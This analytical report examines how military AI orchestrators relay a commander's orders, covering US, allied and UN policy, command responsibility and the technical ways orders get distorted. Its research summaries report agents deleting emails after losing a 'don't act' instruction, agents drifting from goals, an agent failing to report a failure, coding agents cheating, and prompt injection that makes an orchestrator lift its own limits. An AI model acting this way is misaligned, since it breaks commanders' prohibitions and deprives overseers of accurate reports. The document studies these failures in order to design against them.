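The argument over definitions became urgent on 5 June 2026, when President Trump ordered the Department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. In his memorandum, he told the Department to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. He also called for AI systems that respect the chain of command. The directive had figured prominently in the Department's dispute with Anthropic earlier that year.

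A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary to warn against a rapid rewrite that would shorten testing or leave commanders less room for judgment. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued that better definitions would not be enough and that engineers should build human control into the systems themselves. A weapon can meet a definition and still have a stop button that doesn't work. This concern is compatible with Gallego's.

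The 90 days ran out on 3 September. There is no firm public evidence that the Department has reissued the directive, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules. Congress should learn of any change before the public does, because the fiscal 2024 defence law requires the Department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of it.

### The defence bill for 2027

A directive is easy to change because the Department writes it. Congress can put the same rules into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Committees in both chambers tried to do so in June 2026.

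The Senate Armed Services Committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the text largely follows a bill by Senators Coons and Reed and borrows from another by Senator Mark Kelly. Kelly wanted humans to retain authority over the lethal use of force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. "Ultimate human responsibility" is an odd design requirement, because a commander may be responsible for a machine she cannot stop.

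The committee's more detailed requirements would make the phrase more specific. Human operators must be able to supervise the system, intervene or stop it, and fall back on manual control. The system must give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. If the drone attacked the wrong ship, these records could help investigators work out whether the error began with the commander's words, the orchestrator or the drone's camera. The committee would also create a central record of failures and near misses.

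The committee gave much of the work of checking the weapons to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Department had proposed to cut by two-thirds. But Liang notes that the senators largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The House committee went further on planning software. It would have the Department write rules for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about using force, including software for planning operations and developing targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" and said the military had used a lot of AI to plan strikes in the war with Iran. In his view, the different kinds of expertise on a human planning staff provide checks and balances, while nobody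 can easily trace how an AI system reached its plan. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender supported oversight in the same article but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the software improved.

The House text would also require procedures to identify which people authorise, supervise and can terminate each use of force. In the strait, the relief operator who takes over at midnight would then know whether he may unlock the drone's weapons. The provision might not cover the search plan, though, because a search without an attack may not count as a decision about using force.

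House and Senate negotiators had a compromise bill ready on 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It includes a section on operational autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. The negotiators could change or drop what either committee had written about human responsibility, so the June wording indicates what the committees wanted but may not match what the law now requires.

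### Britain, NATO and China

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Such involvement may mean live supervision, or only that a person set the system's limits beforehand, so the British standard is roughly as permissive as the American one.

An older British definition bears more directly on orchestrators. The ministry's 2017 doctrine on uncrewed aircraft reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction". The American orchestrator is now supposed, roughly, to turn a commander's intent into action by machines. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the British definition was out of step with those of most other governments. The definition was so demanding that Britain could say it had no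 plans to build autonomous weapons while working on systems that others would have called autonomous.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits its members to six principles, including clear human responsibility and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These principles apply to military AI in general, including planning software that isn't part of a weapon. The US department's AI principles, which the directive reproduces, are similarly broad. But each principle is only a sentence or two long, and neither set specifies which of an orchestrator's choices a commander must approve.

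Chinese practice is harder to judge because the People's Liberation Army publishes little of its command doctrine. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China listed five features of the weapons that concerned it, including a lack of human control throughout the task and no way to stop the weapon once it had started. A 2022 Chinese paper distinguished unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, which stay under human control and which people can suspend at any time.

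These diplomatic papers reveal little about what a Chinese commander may delegate to software. Elsa Kania studied Chinese-language military writing for *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) and found authors who expected combat to become too fast for human minds. She thought the Chinese military might be less reluctant than the U.S. military to take people out of the loop. Much of her evidence came from articles by officers and scholars, which show what people in the military were discussing but not what its regulations permit.

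### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2019 the members agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines. They also agreed that the weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. The United States, Russia and China all accepted these principles, which are not binding.

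The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. At the review conference in November 2026, more than 100 states wanted a new law, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pushed to negotiate one within a year. The talks broke down on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The members settled for a mandate to "elaborate by consensus" a text that may carry no legal obligations.

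Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the talks will continue until 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of formal negotiations to American opposition as well. Until states agree on something else, the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. These laws require the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. This rule is awkward to apply when software did much of the planning.

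### Nuclear weapons

Governments have been more willing to make promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of and involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using them. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The affirmation was one sentence in the accounts of the meeting, with no means of verification. It still committed China publicly to the idea, but Russia joined neither pledge.

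The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so a president could honour it by personally choosing between options that software wrote, after a warning that software produced. The 2022 pledge also covers that earlier work because it includes the word "informing", although it is easy to claim that a person was "involved" in reviewing a list.

The Senate committee's provision resembles the narrower pledge and would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not include Senator Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to select nuclear targets.

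### Punishing someone when the subordinate is a machine

Armed forces hold commanders responsible in more than one way. A navy may relieve a captain of command if the ship runs aground while the captain is asleep, even if nobody committed a crime. Command responsibility in the legal sense is narrower, because it covers only crimes that subordinates committed, and harsher, because the commander can go to prison for them.

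The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, sets out the usual conditions for command responsibility. The commander must have had effective control over the forces, which the court that tried war crimes in the former Yugoslavia described as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. She must have known about the crimes, or should have known given the circumstances. She must also have failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent or stop them or to have the offenders investigated. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the Rome Statute, but command responsibility also exists in customary law, which binds them.

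A commander's distance from subordinates can affect the commander's legal responsibility even when all the subordinates are people. In 2018 the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. The appeal judges found that the trial court had paid too little attention to how difficult it was for a remote commander to investigate troops in a foreign country.

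Suppose the drone in the strait sinks a fishing boat at 03:00 because the weapons lock never reached it. A drone has no criminal intent, so it can't commit a war crime, and the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. She can't punish the drone or send it for trial, and switching it off only prevents further attacks. The US Army's rule that commanders never delegate responsibility still applies to her, but that is a professional duty and doesn't establish criminal guilt.

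Some lawyers think existing law is adequate. The American law professor Michael Schmitt has argued that a human can be accountable for a weapon's attack without controlling that particular engagement. If the commander launches a drone that she knows can't distinguish fishing boats from patrol vessels, she is guilty of her own act, and nobody needs to treat the drone as a subordinate. This reasoning depends on what she knew, so it doesn't help when the orchestrator lost the lock without alerting her.

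One proposal is therefore to convict commanders for recklessness, meaning that they knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. She would be liable under this standard if she sent the drone out again after the lock had disappeared on two earlier missions. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, so states would have to change its rules or rely on their own courts. Extending liability to simple carelessness would make more people liable, but it could punish the commander for an engineer's mistake that she had little chance of finding.

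Rebecca Crootof, another American law professor, proposed a different solution in *War Torts* (2016). States would have to compensate the victims of serious violations by autonomous weapons even if nobody intended the harm. The fishermen's families could then receive compensation without proving which line of code failed. A state might treat the payments as a routine expense, but it would at least have a financial reason to buy better software. The difficulty is that the states with the most autonomous weapons would have to agree to pay.

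The House committee's plan to identify the responsible people in advance is more modest and probably easier to adopt. It would not create a new crime, but it would prevent the commander, the operator and the engineer from each claiming afterwards that someone else had been in charge. Naming someone is fair only if that person can see what the system is doing and stop it. Whether they can is largely a technical matter, covered in "Making human authority enforceable".

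### Three standards for the same order

Much of the international argument is over which of a few phrases to use. Campaigners for a treaty generally favour "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the phrase more precise with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people in charge and to the relevant facts. Tracing means that its actions lead back to at least one person who understood what it could do and accepted responsibility for it. An orchestrator that cuts inside the 12-mile limit to save fuel fails the tracking condition. If nobody involved understood that it could do so, it also fails the tracing condition.

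The United States has objected to the word "control". It argued in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that machines should help carry out people's intentions, and that automation may do this better than manual control. A homing missile is more likely to hit the ship the pilot meant to hit than an unguided bomb is. The United States therefore defends "appropriate human judgment", which allows the commander to make her decision before launch. This argument is good for missiles that have one target but weaker for a drone that searches for six hours, because the facts behind her decision may change during the search.

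Meaningful human command is less familiar. The Australian researcher Kate Devitt used the phrase in a 2023 work about weapons that act too fast, or over too long a period, for a person to supervise. She proposed an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients decide about their medical treatment before they lose the ability to choose. After deliberating, a commander would authorise in advance what the machines may do. The Swarm Forge solicitation used the phrase in 2026. The concept appeals to people who want large swarms because it doesn't require someone to supervise every drone.

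The comparison with medicine also reveals a weakness, because a patient's directive is always incomplete and a doctor has to interpret it when something unexpected happens. In the strait, the orchestrator would do the interpreting. The phrase also has no agreed definition. If it follows the ordinary distinction between command and control, the commander must set the purposes, limits and acceptable risks herself, and the software may handle the rest.

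The strait order separates the three standards fairly well, particularly if one includes the engineer's penalty that sent the boat south.

| | Attacking a contact | Staying 12 miles off the coast | The penalty of 8 for risking the boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | She must understand what the drone has found and be able to stop the attack | Treaty proposals concern attacks, but tracking would cover the limit | Probably outside treaty proposals |
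| Appropriate human judgment | Her choice of target is enough if the weapon and display meet the directive | Applies to where an armed drone may attack, but not to an unarmed boat | Outside the directive if the boat is unarmed |
| Meaningful human command | She must set the rule for attacking and decide who else may authorise it | Violated if the software chooses the coast without telling her | Violated if the engineer decides how much risk is acceptable |

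All three standards can accommodate "do not engage without my word", the easiest part of her order to turn into a rule. They differ much more over the search, where no weapon fires and the software makes most of the decisions. Only meaningful human command clearly covers the penalty, whether or not the boat is armed.

It is also the easiest to satisfy on paper. A department could have her sign a paragraph of intent in the evening and describe everything that happened overnight as her command. To prevent this, a definition would have to specify which of the software's additions she must see before the vehicles move.

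## How an intermediary can change an order

A radio mast can garble an order or fail to send it, but it can't misinterpret one. Relaying an order means passing it on unchanged, and engineers have simple ways to check for that. For example, the sender computes a checksum, a short number based on the characters of the message, and the receiver computes it again. If a character has changed, the two numbers will almost certainly differ.

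The naval commander said, "Search the strait until 0600, stay 12 miles off the coast, report contacts, do not engage without my word." Her boat and drone need coordinates, times and weapon settings, so an orchestrator has to interpret her order before passing it on. Its output should differ from her sentence, and no checksum can establish that the two mean the same thing.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which examines teams of software agents built on language models, notes that a message can be in a valid format but have incomplete or outdated content. Suppose the commander widens the limit from 12 miles to 15 at 03:00, and the drone then receives a correctly formatted task that still gives the limit as 12 miles. The task will pass every check on the communications. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), standard designs also lack a step in which the receiving agent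 checks that it has understood what the sender meant.

### Words with more than one reading

Some changes happen because the order is ambiguous. If a commander tells a program to wait for "my word" before firing, the phrase might mean her own voice, or it might include the officer who relieves her. If she says "carry on" while looking at the search pattern, the program could take that as permission to fire.

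A person who receives an ambiguous order often works out its meaning from context or asks. Intermediary software can ask too, but if it asks about every ambiguity, it saves the commander little work. So it chooses one reading and records it, which makes the record more precise than her order was. The next program in the chain receives an entry such as "authorising officer: watch commander", with no indication that other readings were possible. The software could reduce this problem by marking the entries it guessed and keeping those marks attached as the order moves down the chain.

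### How a prohibition disappears

"Do not engage without my word" could change like this over one night.

| Stage | Wording | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| The commander's order | Do not engage without my word | |
| Mission record | Weapons locked until the commander authorises | Jamming no longer counts as engaging |
| Task for the drone | Engagement requires authorisation | Other people may now authorise |
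| Summary at the midnight change of watch | Engagement authorisation pending | Approval now sounds likely |
| New task at 02:00 | Search the northern half and report contacts | The prohibition has gone |

Each version is a fairly natural shortening of the one above it. Omitting the sentence from the last version may do no harm if the drone has a separate lock that only a valid permission can open. But if the drone's software decides whether to fire by reading its instructions, the omission removes the safeguard.

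Something very close to this happened in an experiment with email. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so systems that run for hours periodically replace the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

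The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of them. In the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction, the agent deleted emails in 28. Losing the instruction therefore made a violation much more likely. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, deletions fell from 30 sessions in 100 to 13.

Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of instructions and summarising methods, and on average only 17 percent of the instructions survived being summarised. Results varied widely with the setting, even for a single model. GPT-5.4-mini kept as many as 98 percent in one setting and under 7 percent in another. A program that extracted the user's limits and stored them apart from the summary preserved more than 90 percent. For the strait, this suggests keeping the weapons rule in a fixed record that no summary can rewrite.

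Prohibitions seem especially likely to be lost when a model summarizes its instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 constraints that people had given to coding agents in real working sessions. Summaries dropped 6.2 percent of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8 percent of the instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what is needed to continue the task, and prohibitions aren't. The drone in the strait, for example, needs a search area to do its task but not a weapons rule.

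A model may also stop following a prohibition that is still in the text it is given. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials on 12 models that were given rules about how to format answers. One model, Mistral Large 3, obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73 percent of trials at the fifth turn of a conversation and in 33 percent at the sixteenth. Over the same turns, it always included a required incident number. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, showed almost no decline. Gamage didn't test whether compliance with more serious prohibitions, such as a ban on firing, declines at the same rate.

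A watch officer would notice if the drone stopped sending contact reports, because it must produce them. If the reports keep arriving on time, she may conclude that the drone is following all of its orders, even though the part about weapons no longer has any effect.

### Losses between one agent and the next

An orchestrator can also leave something out when it hands over a task. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a system in which a coding agent sees only what the orchestrator writes in each request, and every request starts a new conversation. In one run, the orchestrator requested a program to review a contract but left out the name of the data field that would hold the contract. The coding agent guessed three plausible names, all wrong, so the finished program never read the contract.

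Information also gets lost on the way up. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an agent that failed to retrieve economic figures from a website and didn't report the failure, so the orchestrator kept sending it requests that ran into the same obstacle. In the strait, fog might blind the drone's camera over a third of its area. If the drone reports only that it has found no contacts, the commander will assume the whole area is empty. Telling agents to report such failures brought only limited gains in the experiments.

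### Initiative or insubordination

In the examples so far, the software has lost or blurred something the commander wanted to keep. But she would also want it to make some changes. If intelligence arrives at 01:00 that a patrol boat has left a nearby harbour, she may be glad that the orchestrator has moved the drone to watch the harbour mouth.

In a case that Richard and colleagues call "Initiative or insubordination", an imagined system reorders priorities across several levels of command. It turns broad direction from the top into guidance for the levels below. Its agents exchange summaries in ordinary language, and it changes priorities without being asked. The new priorities look the same whether it has responded to fresh intelligence or misread the commander's intent.

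The confusion then spreads down the chain of command. A change of priorities at one level triggers new tasks at the level below, where officers see only a sensible-looking order. By the time the commander notices something odd, several units may have moved without any of their officers knowing why.

Richard and colleagues class the reordering as control, which may understate the problem. If setting priorities is part of command, the system has taken over some of the commander's job, even though it did so through many small adjustments.

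The strait order makes the difficulty worse because it doesn't state a purpose. If the commander wants to know whether warships are coming through, moving the drone to the harbour mouth is good initiative. If she is looking for mines before a convoy passes at dawn, the move leaves half the strait unsearched. The orchestrator has to infer her purpose from an order that fits both. One more sentence explaining it would have helped, which is why armies teach officers to state their intent.

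The system could also give its reason for each change, for example "moved drone to harbour mouth because the purpose is to detect warships". If it has misread the commander's intent, the reason will still be coherent, but she will be able to see the mistake in it. This works as long as the stated reason is the one that drove the change and she has time to read it.

### Drifting away from the goal

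A misreading can also develop gradually, without any new intelligence to explain it. *Technical Report* (2025) describes experiments on goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its original instructions. The researchers gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals, or had them first pursue another goal as a means to an end. Over more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), every agent drifted to some degree, though some drifted much more than others. This seems to happen partly because agents increasingly repeat their earlier patterns of behavior as a long task goes on.

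By this mechanism, a drone that flies slowly for three hours to save its battery for a search might keep saving it once the search begins.

Newer agents do better in some conditions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put recent agents in charge of a hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation and told them to maximise profits. They held to this goal well even under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers gave them the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it.

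This matters for any system that hands over its records at a change of watch. Suppose a technician replaces the orchestrator's model with a better one. If the new model reads six hours of log in which the old one had gradually come to neglect the northern half of the strait, it may neglect that half too. Starting the new model from the commander's original order, with the log as background, might be safer. However, trading shares is a very different task from searching a strait, and nobody has published a comparable test on a military orchestrator.

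### Hostile text

An enemy can try to cause any of these changes by planting text that the model mistakes for an instruction. This can work because language models receive instructions and information in the same form and don't reliably tell them apart.

Richard and colleagues point out that this is harder to test for when an agent chooses its own sources, because testers can't list in advance everything it will read. The hostile text would only need to make the orchestrator treat a limit as expired. The orchestrator would then write the false order itself, and the vehicles would receive it from the sender they normally obey.

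### How small errors add up

If each relay in a chain independently preserves the meaning of an order with probability 0.98, the probability that the meaning survives *n* relays is 0.98ⁿ.

| Relays | Chance that the meaning survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 |

If each relay preserves an order's meaning 98 percent of the time, almost one order in five arrives with a different meaning after ten relays. To get 95 percent of orders through ten relays unchanged, each relay would have to be right about 99.5 percent of the time. If the 98 percent applies separately to each of the strait order's five parts, the chance that all five survive ten relays would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36.

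*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a similar result for evidence. When a chain only passes a signal along, each step multiplies the signal's strength by its own reliability, so a longer chain can only weaken the signal. The chain can improve on its input only if some step adds new information. For example, a boat can check its assigned route against its own chart, which may show that the route crosses land.

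The assumption of independence is convenient, but it can fail in either direction.

The real figure may be better than 0.82. Suppose all ten relays run the same model, and 2 orders in every 100 contain a phrase that this model always misreads. Each relay still gets 98 percent of orders right, but they all fail on the same two, so 98 percent survive the whole chain. However, no relay will catch those two errors, because every relay makes the same mistake.

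The chance that an order keeps its meaning may also be lower, because engineers will probably have measured the 0.98 on clean, complete orders, while later relays receive orders that earlier ones have blurred. For example, "Engagement authorisation pending" is easier to misread than "do not engage without my word". If each relay's probability of preserving the meaning is one percentage point lower than the last, falling from 0.98 at the first to 0.89 at the tenth, the chance that the meaning survives all ten is only about 0.51.

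Salle and colleagues gave coding agents three rules against cheating and counted how many were missing from each successive summary. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth. If every summary had independently dropped the remaining rules at the initial rate, about 2.9 would have been missing by the tenth, so the loss was slower than independence predicts. One likely reason is that the models differed so much. Claude Opus 4.6 left out about half a rule per summary on average, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7 of the three. Because the average combines a model that kept most of the rules with one that lost nearly all of them almost immediately, a commander would want the figure for the model she is using.

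As in the email experiment, losing a rule and breaking it were separate events. The coding agents that cheated began doing so before the first summary, so the loss of rules can't explain why they started.

### Messages passed through chains of language models

Several experiments have passed messages through chains of models. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), models translated short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In the original version of one news story, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten trips through Thai, a bus had been fined $50,000. After fifty, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation, though each sentence along the way read quite naturally.

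In practice, a naval order would not be translated through Thai fifty times. The models were also small, with seven to nine billion parameters, although a drone with little computing power may have to run a small model too. Translation through French, German or Dutch did far less damage. The damage was also far smaller when the model had stricter instructions or was set to choose the most probable wording.

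Model size made a large difference in a relay experiment that was closer to an orchestrator's work. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, wrote handover notes that each contained twelve facts, such as names, quantities, deadlines and prohibitions. Six agents then rewrote each note in turn, each seeing only the previous version. Zeng tried five formats, from ordinary prose to strict lists of labelled fields. With a strong model, at least 97.3 percent of the facts survived all six rewrites in every format. With a weak model of 1.5 billion parameters, 61 to 82 percent survived, depending on the format.

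With the strong model, most of the loss happened when the first agent put the original note into the required format. After that, the agents mostly copied it accurately. This suggests that the commander should concentrate on checking the first translation of her words, although the weak model kept losing facts throughout the chain. The strong model kept 97.3 percent of the twelve facts in each note, which still means losing about one fact in every three notes. When it used ordinary language and was instructed to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, it lost none.

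Zeng also planted an error in some of the weak model's chains, replacing a person's name with a false one after the third rewrite. The false name survived to the end in 83 to 100 percent of these chains, depending on the format. This is unsurprising, since nothing else in the note showed that the name was wrong. An accurate relay would likewise preserve the mistake if somebody changed "12 miles" to "2 miles" in an order.

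An orchestrator has to transform what it receives, which may be much harder than passing everything on, as Zeng's agents had to do. Zeng cites a study of delegated planning, *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026), in which accuracy fell from 90.7 percent to 22.5 percent over five stages. Zeng considers the two results compatible because the stages in such pipelines change the content instead of just restating it. If that is right, Zeng's encouraging result for strong models applies to relays, while orchestrators are closer to the loss of accuracy in the planning study.

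*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found a similar effect when models edited documents over 20 interactions. Three frontier models at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, degraded the documents by 25 percent on average. Code was an exception, and 17 of 19 models edited Python files without loss. This is a reason to write the mission record in a strict formal language rather than prose, though only the steps after the first translation into that language would benefit.

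### The Byzantine generals

Computer scientists studied unreliable intermediaries long before language models existed. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, imagines an army camped around an enemy city. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, who can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals, including the commander, may be traitors. In a computer, a traitor is any component that sends conflicting information to different parts of the system, whether through malicious interference or because it is broken.

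A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

With three generals and one traitor, this is impossible if the messages are unsigned. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the second lieutenant tells him, "he said retreat." There are two possible explanations:

- The commander is loyal and ordered both lieutenants to attack. The second lieutenant is lying.
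- The commander is the traitor and ordered one lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat. The second lieutenant is telling the truth.

The first lieutenant receives exactly the same messages in both cases, so he must act the same way in both. He must attack if the commander is loyal, so he must attack whenever the commander tells him to, whatever his colleague says. The second lieutenant must likewise retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat, which breaks the rule that loyal lieutenants obey the same order.

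A fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each of the other two has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different orders, the loyal lieutenants exchange them and all end up with the same three. With no majority, they all follow the same default rule and retreat.

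Coping with *m* traitors requires at least 3*m* + 1 generals. The proof relies on the fact that three generals can't cope with one traitor. Suppose a method let six generals cope with two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two parts, which the method could handle, so the three would have coped with one traitor. Since that is impossible, the method for six can't exist. The same argument rules out any method that lets 3*m* generals or fewer cope with *m* traitors.

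Engineers generally assumed that three computers were enough to tolerate a fault in one of them until *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that four were needed. Under the method in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), four generals, enough to tolerate one traitor, exchange 9 messages to agree on one order. Seven generals, enough to tolerate two traitors, exchange 156. A swarm under jamming may not be able to send that many.

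### What a signature proves

The generals have difficulty because the traitor can misreport what someone else said. A digital signature prevents this. It is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and anyone can check it. If the message changes, the signature no longer matches.

With signed messages, three generals can cope with one traitor, because a lying lieutenant can't forge a "retreat" order from the commander. If the commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants compare the orders, see that he is the traitor, and follow a rule they agreed on beforehand. Lamport and colleagues used signatures to solve the problem for any number of traitors, as long as the loyal generals could still reach one another.

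Armed forces already authenticate important orders, for example with nuclear codes. The commander in the strait could sign her orders too, which would stop an enemy from sending the drone a false order in her name.

If a commander signs a sentence ordering a drone to search along a coast, her signature proves that she issued those words and that nobody has altered them. But the drone flies on coordinates and settings that an orchestrator produces from the sentence, and her signature doesn't cover those. The orchestrator can sign them with its own key, which proves that they came from the orchestrator. Both signatures can be valid while the drone searches along the wrong coast, because neither proves that the coordinates are a faithful translation of the sentence.

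An enemy who can't forge a signature may still be able to exploit the same gap by using hostile text to influence the program authorized to sign.

Agreement among the vehicles doesn't protect against a wrong order either. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method guarantees only that all the processors use the same value. If ten drones are told to stay 12 miles off the wrong coast, they can check with one another and all agree on that order.

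### Reading the order back

Read-back lets the commander check the limits that the software derived from her words. She could then sign those limits, which the vehicles can use, instead of her original sentence. Each vehicle could check that it held the limits she had approved.

The orchestrator would still have to divide the work and adjust it through the night, and she can't sign every change of course. She could sign the area, the distance from each coast, the stop time and the weapons rule, and leave the routes unsigned. Her signature would then cover roughly the decisions that belong to command, and the orchestrator would handle those that belong to control. Any change to a signed limit would need her signature again.

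If the drone sends back the limits it holds, the commander can check whether any were lost on the way. The orchestrator's own mission record shows her only the limits the orchestrator has recorded. The drone would have to repeat the read-back during the mission, since a read-back at 20:00 can't reveal that a limit disappeared at midnight.

Translating the drone's settings back into plain English may hide a mistake if the same model translates in both directions. The model could turn "the coast" into the hostile coast when it writes the settings, then turn the hostile coast back into "the coast" for the read-back. The commander would see her own words and approve them. A map with the forbidden water shaded would avoid this. Read-back also takes time and attention, and a commander who has approved forty correct read-backs may not look closely at the next.

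### A second, independent channel

Lamport and colleagues also considered generals who can't all reach one another directly. If every message from the commander to a lieutenant has to pass through traitors, no method can guarantee that the lieutenant receives the order. A fleet with a single orchestrator is in this position whenever the orchestrator fails. Signatures would let a boat detect a forged order, but the orchestrator could still withhold a real one.

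The commander therefore needs another route to her vehicles. This can be a simple separate radio that carries only a few fixed, signed messages, such as "stop", "return" and "weapons locked". These messages need no interpretation, so the radio works as a relay and not as a translator. It can carry the part of the search order she would most regret losing, but not the whole order.

For the rest of the order, a second program could translate the same sentence separately and compare its result with the orchestrator's. If each program makes a mistake in 2 percent of orders, and the mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.04 percent. They will disagree in about 4 percent, and somebody will have to ask the commander which version she meant. But if half of each program's mistakes have a common cause, such as similar training or the same outdated chart, both will be wrong in at least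 1 percent of orders, about 25 times as often. Buying the second program from a different company helps only if that company didn't build it on the same model as the first.

Some mistakes would go undetected even with two completely separate programs. "The coast" is ambiguous in the commander's sentence, and both programs may reasonably interpret it as the hostile coast. She meant both coasts, but more comparison between machines won't reveal that.

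When the two channels disagree, the vehicles need a default action until their commander answers. In "The Byzantine Generals Problem", by Lamport and colleagues, the generals retreat if no order arrives. Keeping the weapons locked is a reasonable equivalent during a search, but it could be wrong for a drone protecting a ship under attack.

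## Delay, lost contact and what a machine does in silence

At 02:50 the naval commander orders her drone to attack a patrol boat that is closing on a convoy. A minute later, a second report identifies the boat as a coastguard vessel carrying rescued fishermen, and she orders the drone to stop. Her stop order is unambiguous, unaltered and validly signed, but it reaches the drone seven seconds after the missile has launched.

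### Where the time goes

Distance is rarely the main cause of delay. A signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite, at about 36,000 kilometres, and back down. Jamming, queues and approvals can add minutes.

A radio under jamming usually repeats a message until it gets an acknowledgement. If the jammer destroys nine transmissions in ten and the radio tries every two seconds, a message needs ten attempts on average. The chance that the first 20 attempts all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so roughly one message in eight has still not arrived after 40 seconds.

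Orders can also wait inside the orchestrator. Suppose it takes an average of six seconds to process a message, so it can handle ten a minute. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and processing times vary at random, a message spends an average of 1/(*μ* − *λ*) minutes in the orchestrator, where *μ* is the number of messages it can process per minute and *λ* is the number that arrive per minute.

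| Messages arriving per minute | Average time in the orchestrator |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12 seconds |
| 8 | 30 seconds |
| 9 | 1 minute |
| 9.5 | 2 minutes |

Going from 5 messages a minute to 9.5 nearly doubles the work but makes the wait ten times as long. The orchestrator will probably be busiest during a fight, when the vehicles report most and the commander most needs a quick response. Designers can reduce the problem by letting a stop order jump the queue.

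If a second officer has to confirm each order, the order also has to wait until somebody finds him. This may be worthwhile for an attack, since a few minutes' thought can prevent a disaster, but for a stop order it mostly adds delay. It therefore makes sense to require a second approval for orders that loosen a limit and not for orders that tighten one. But anyone who stole one officer's credentials could then halt the whole fleet.

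### The intervention window

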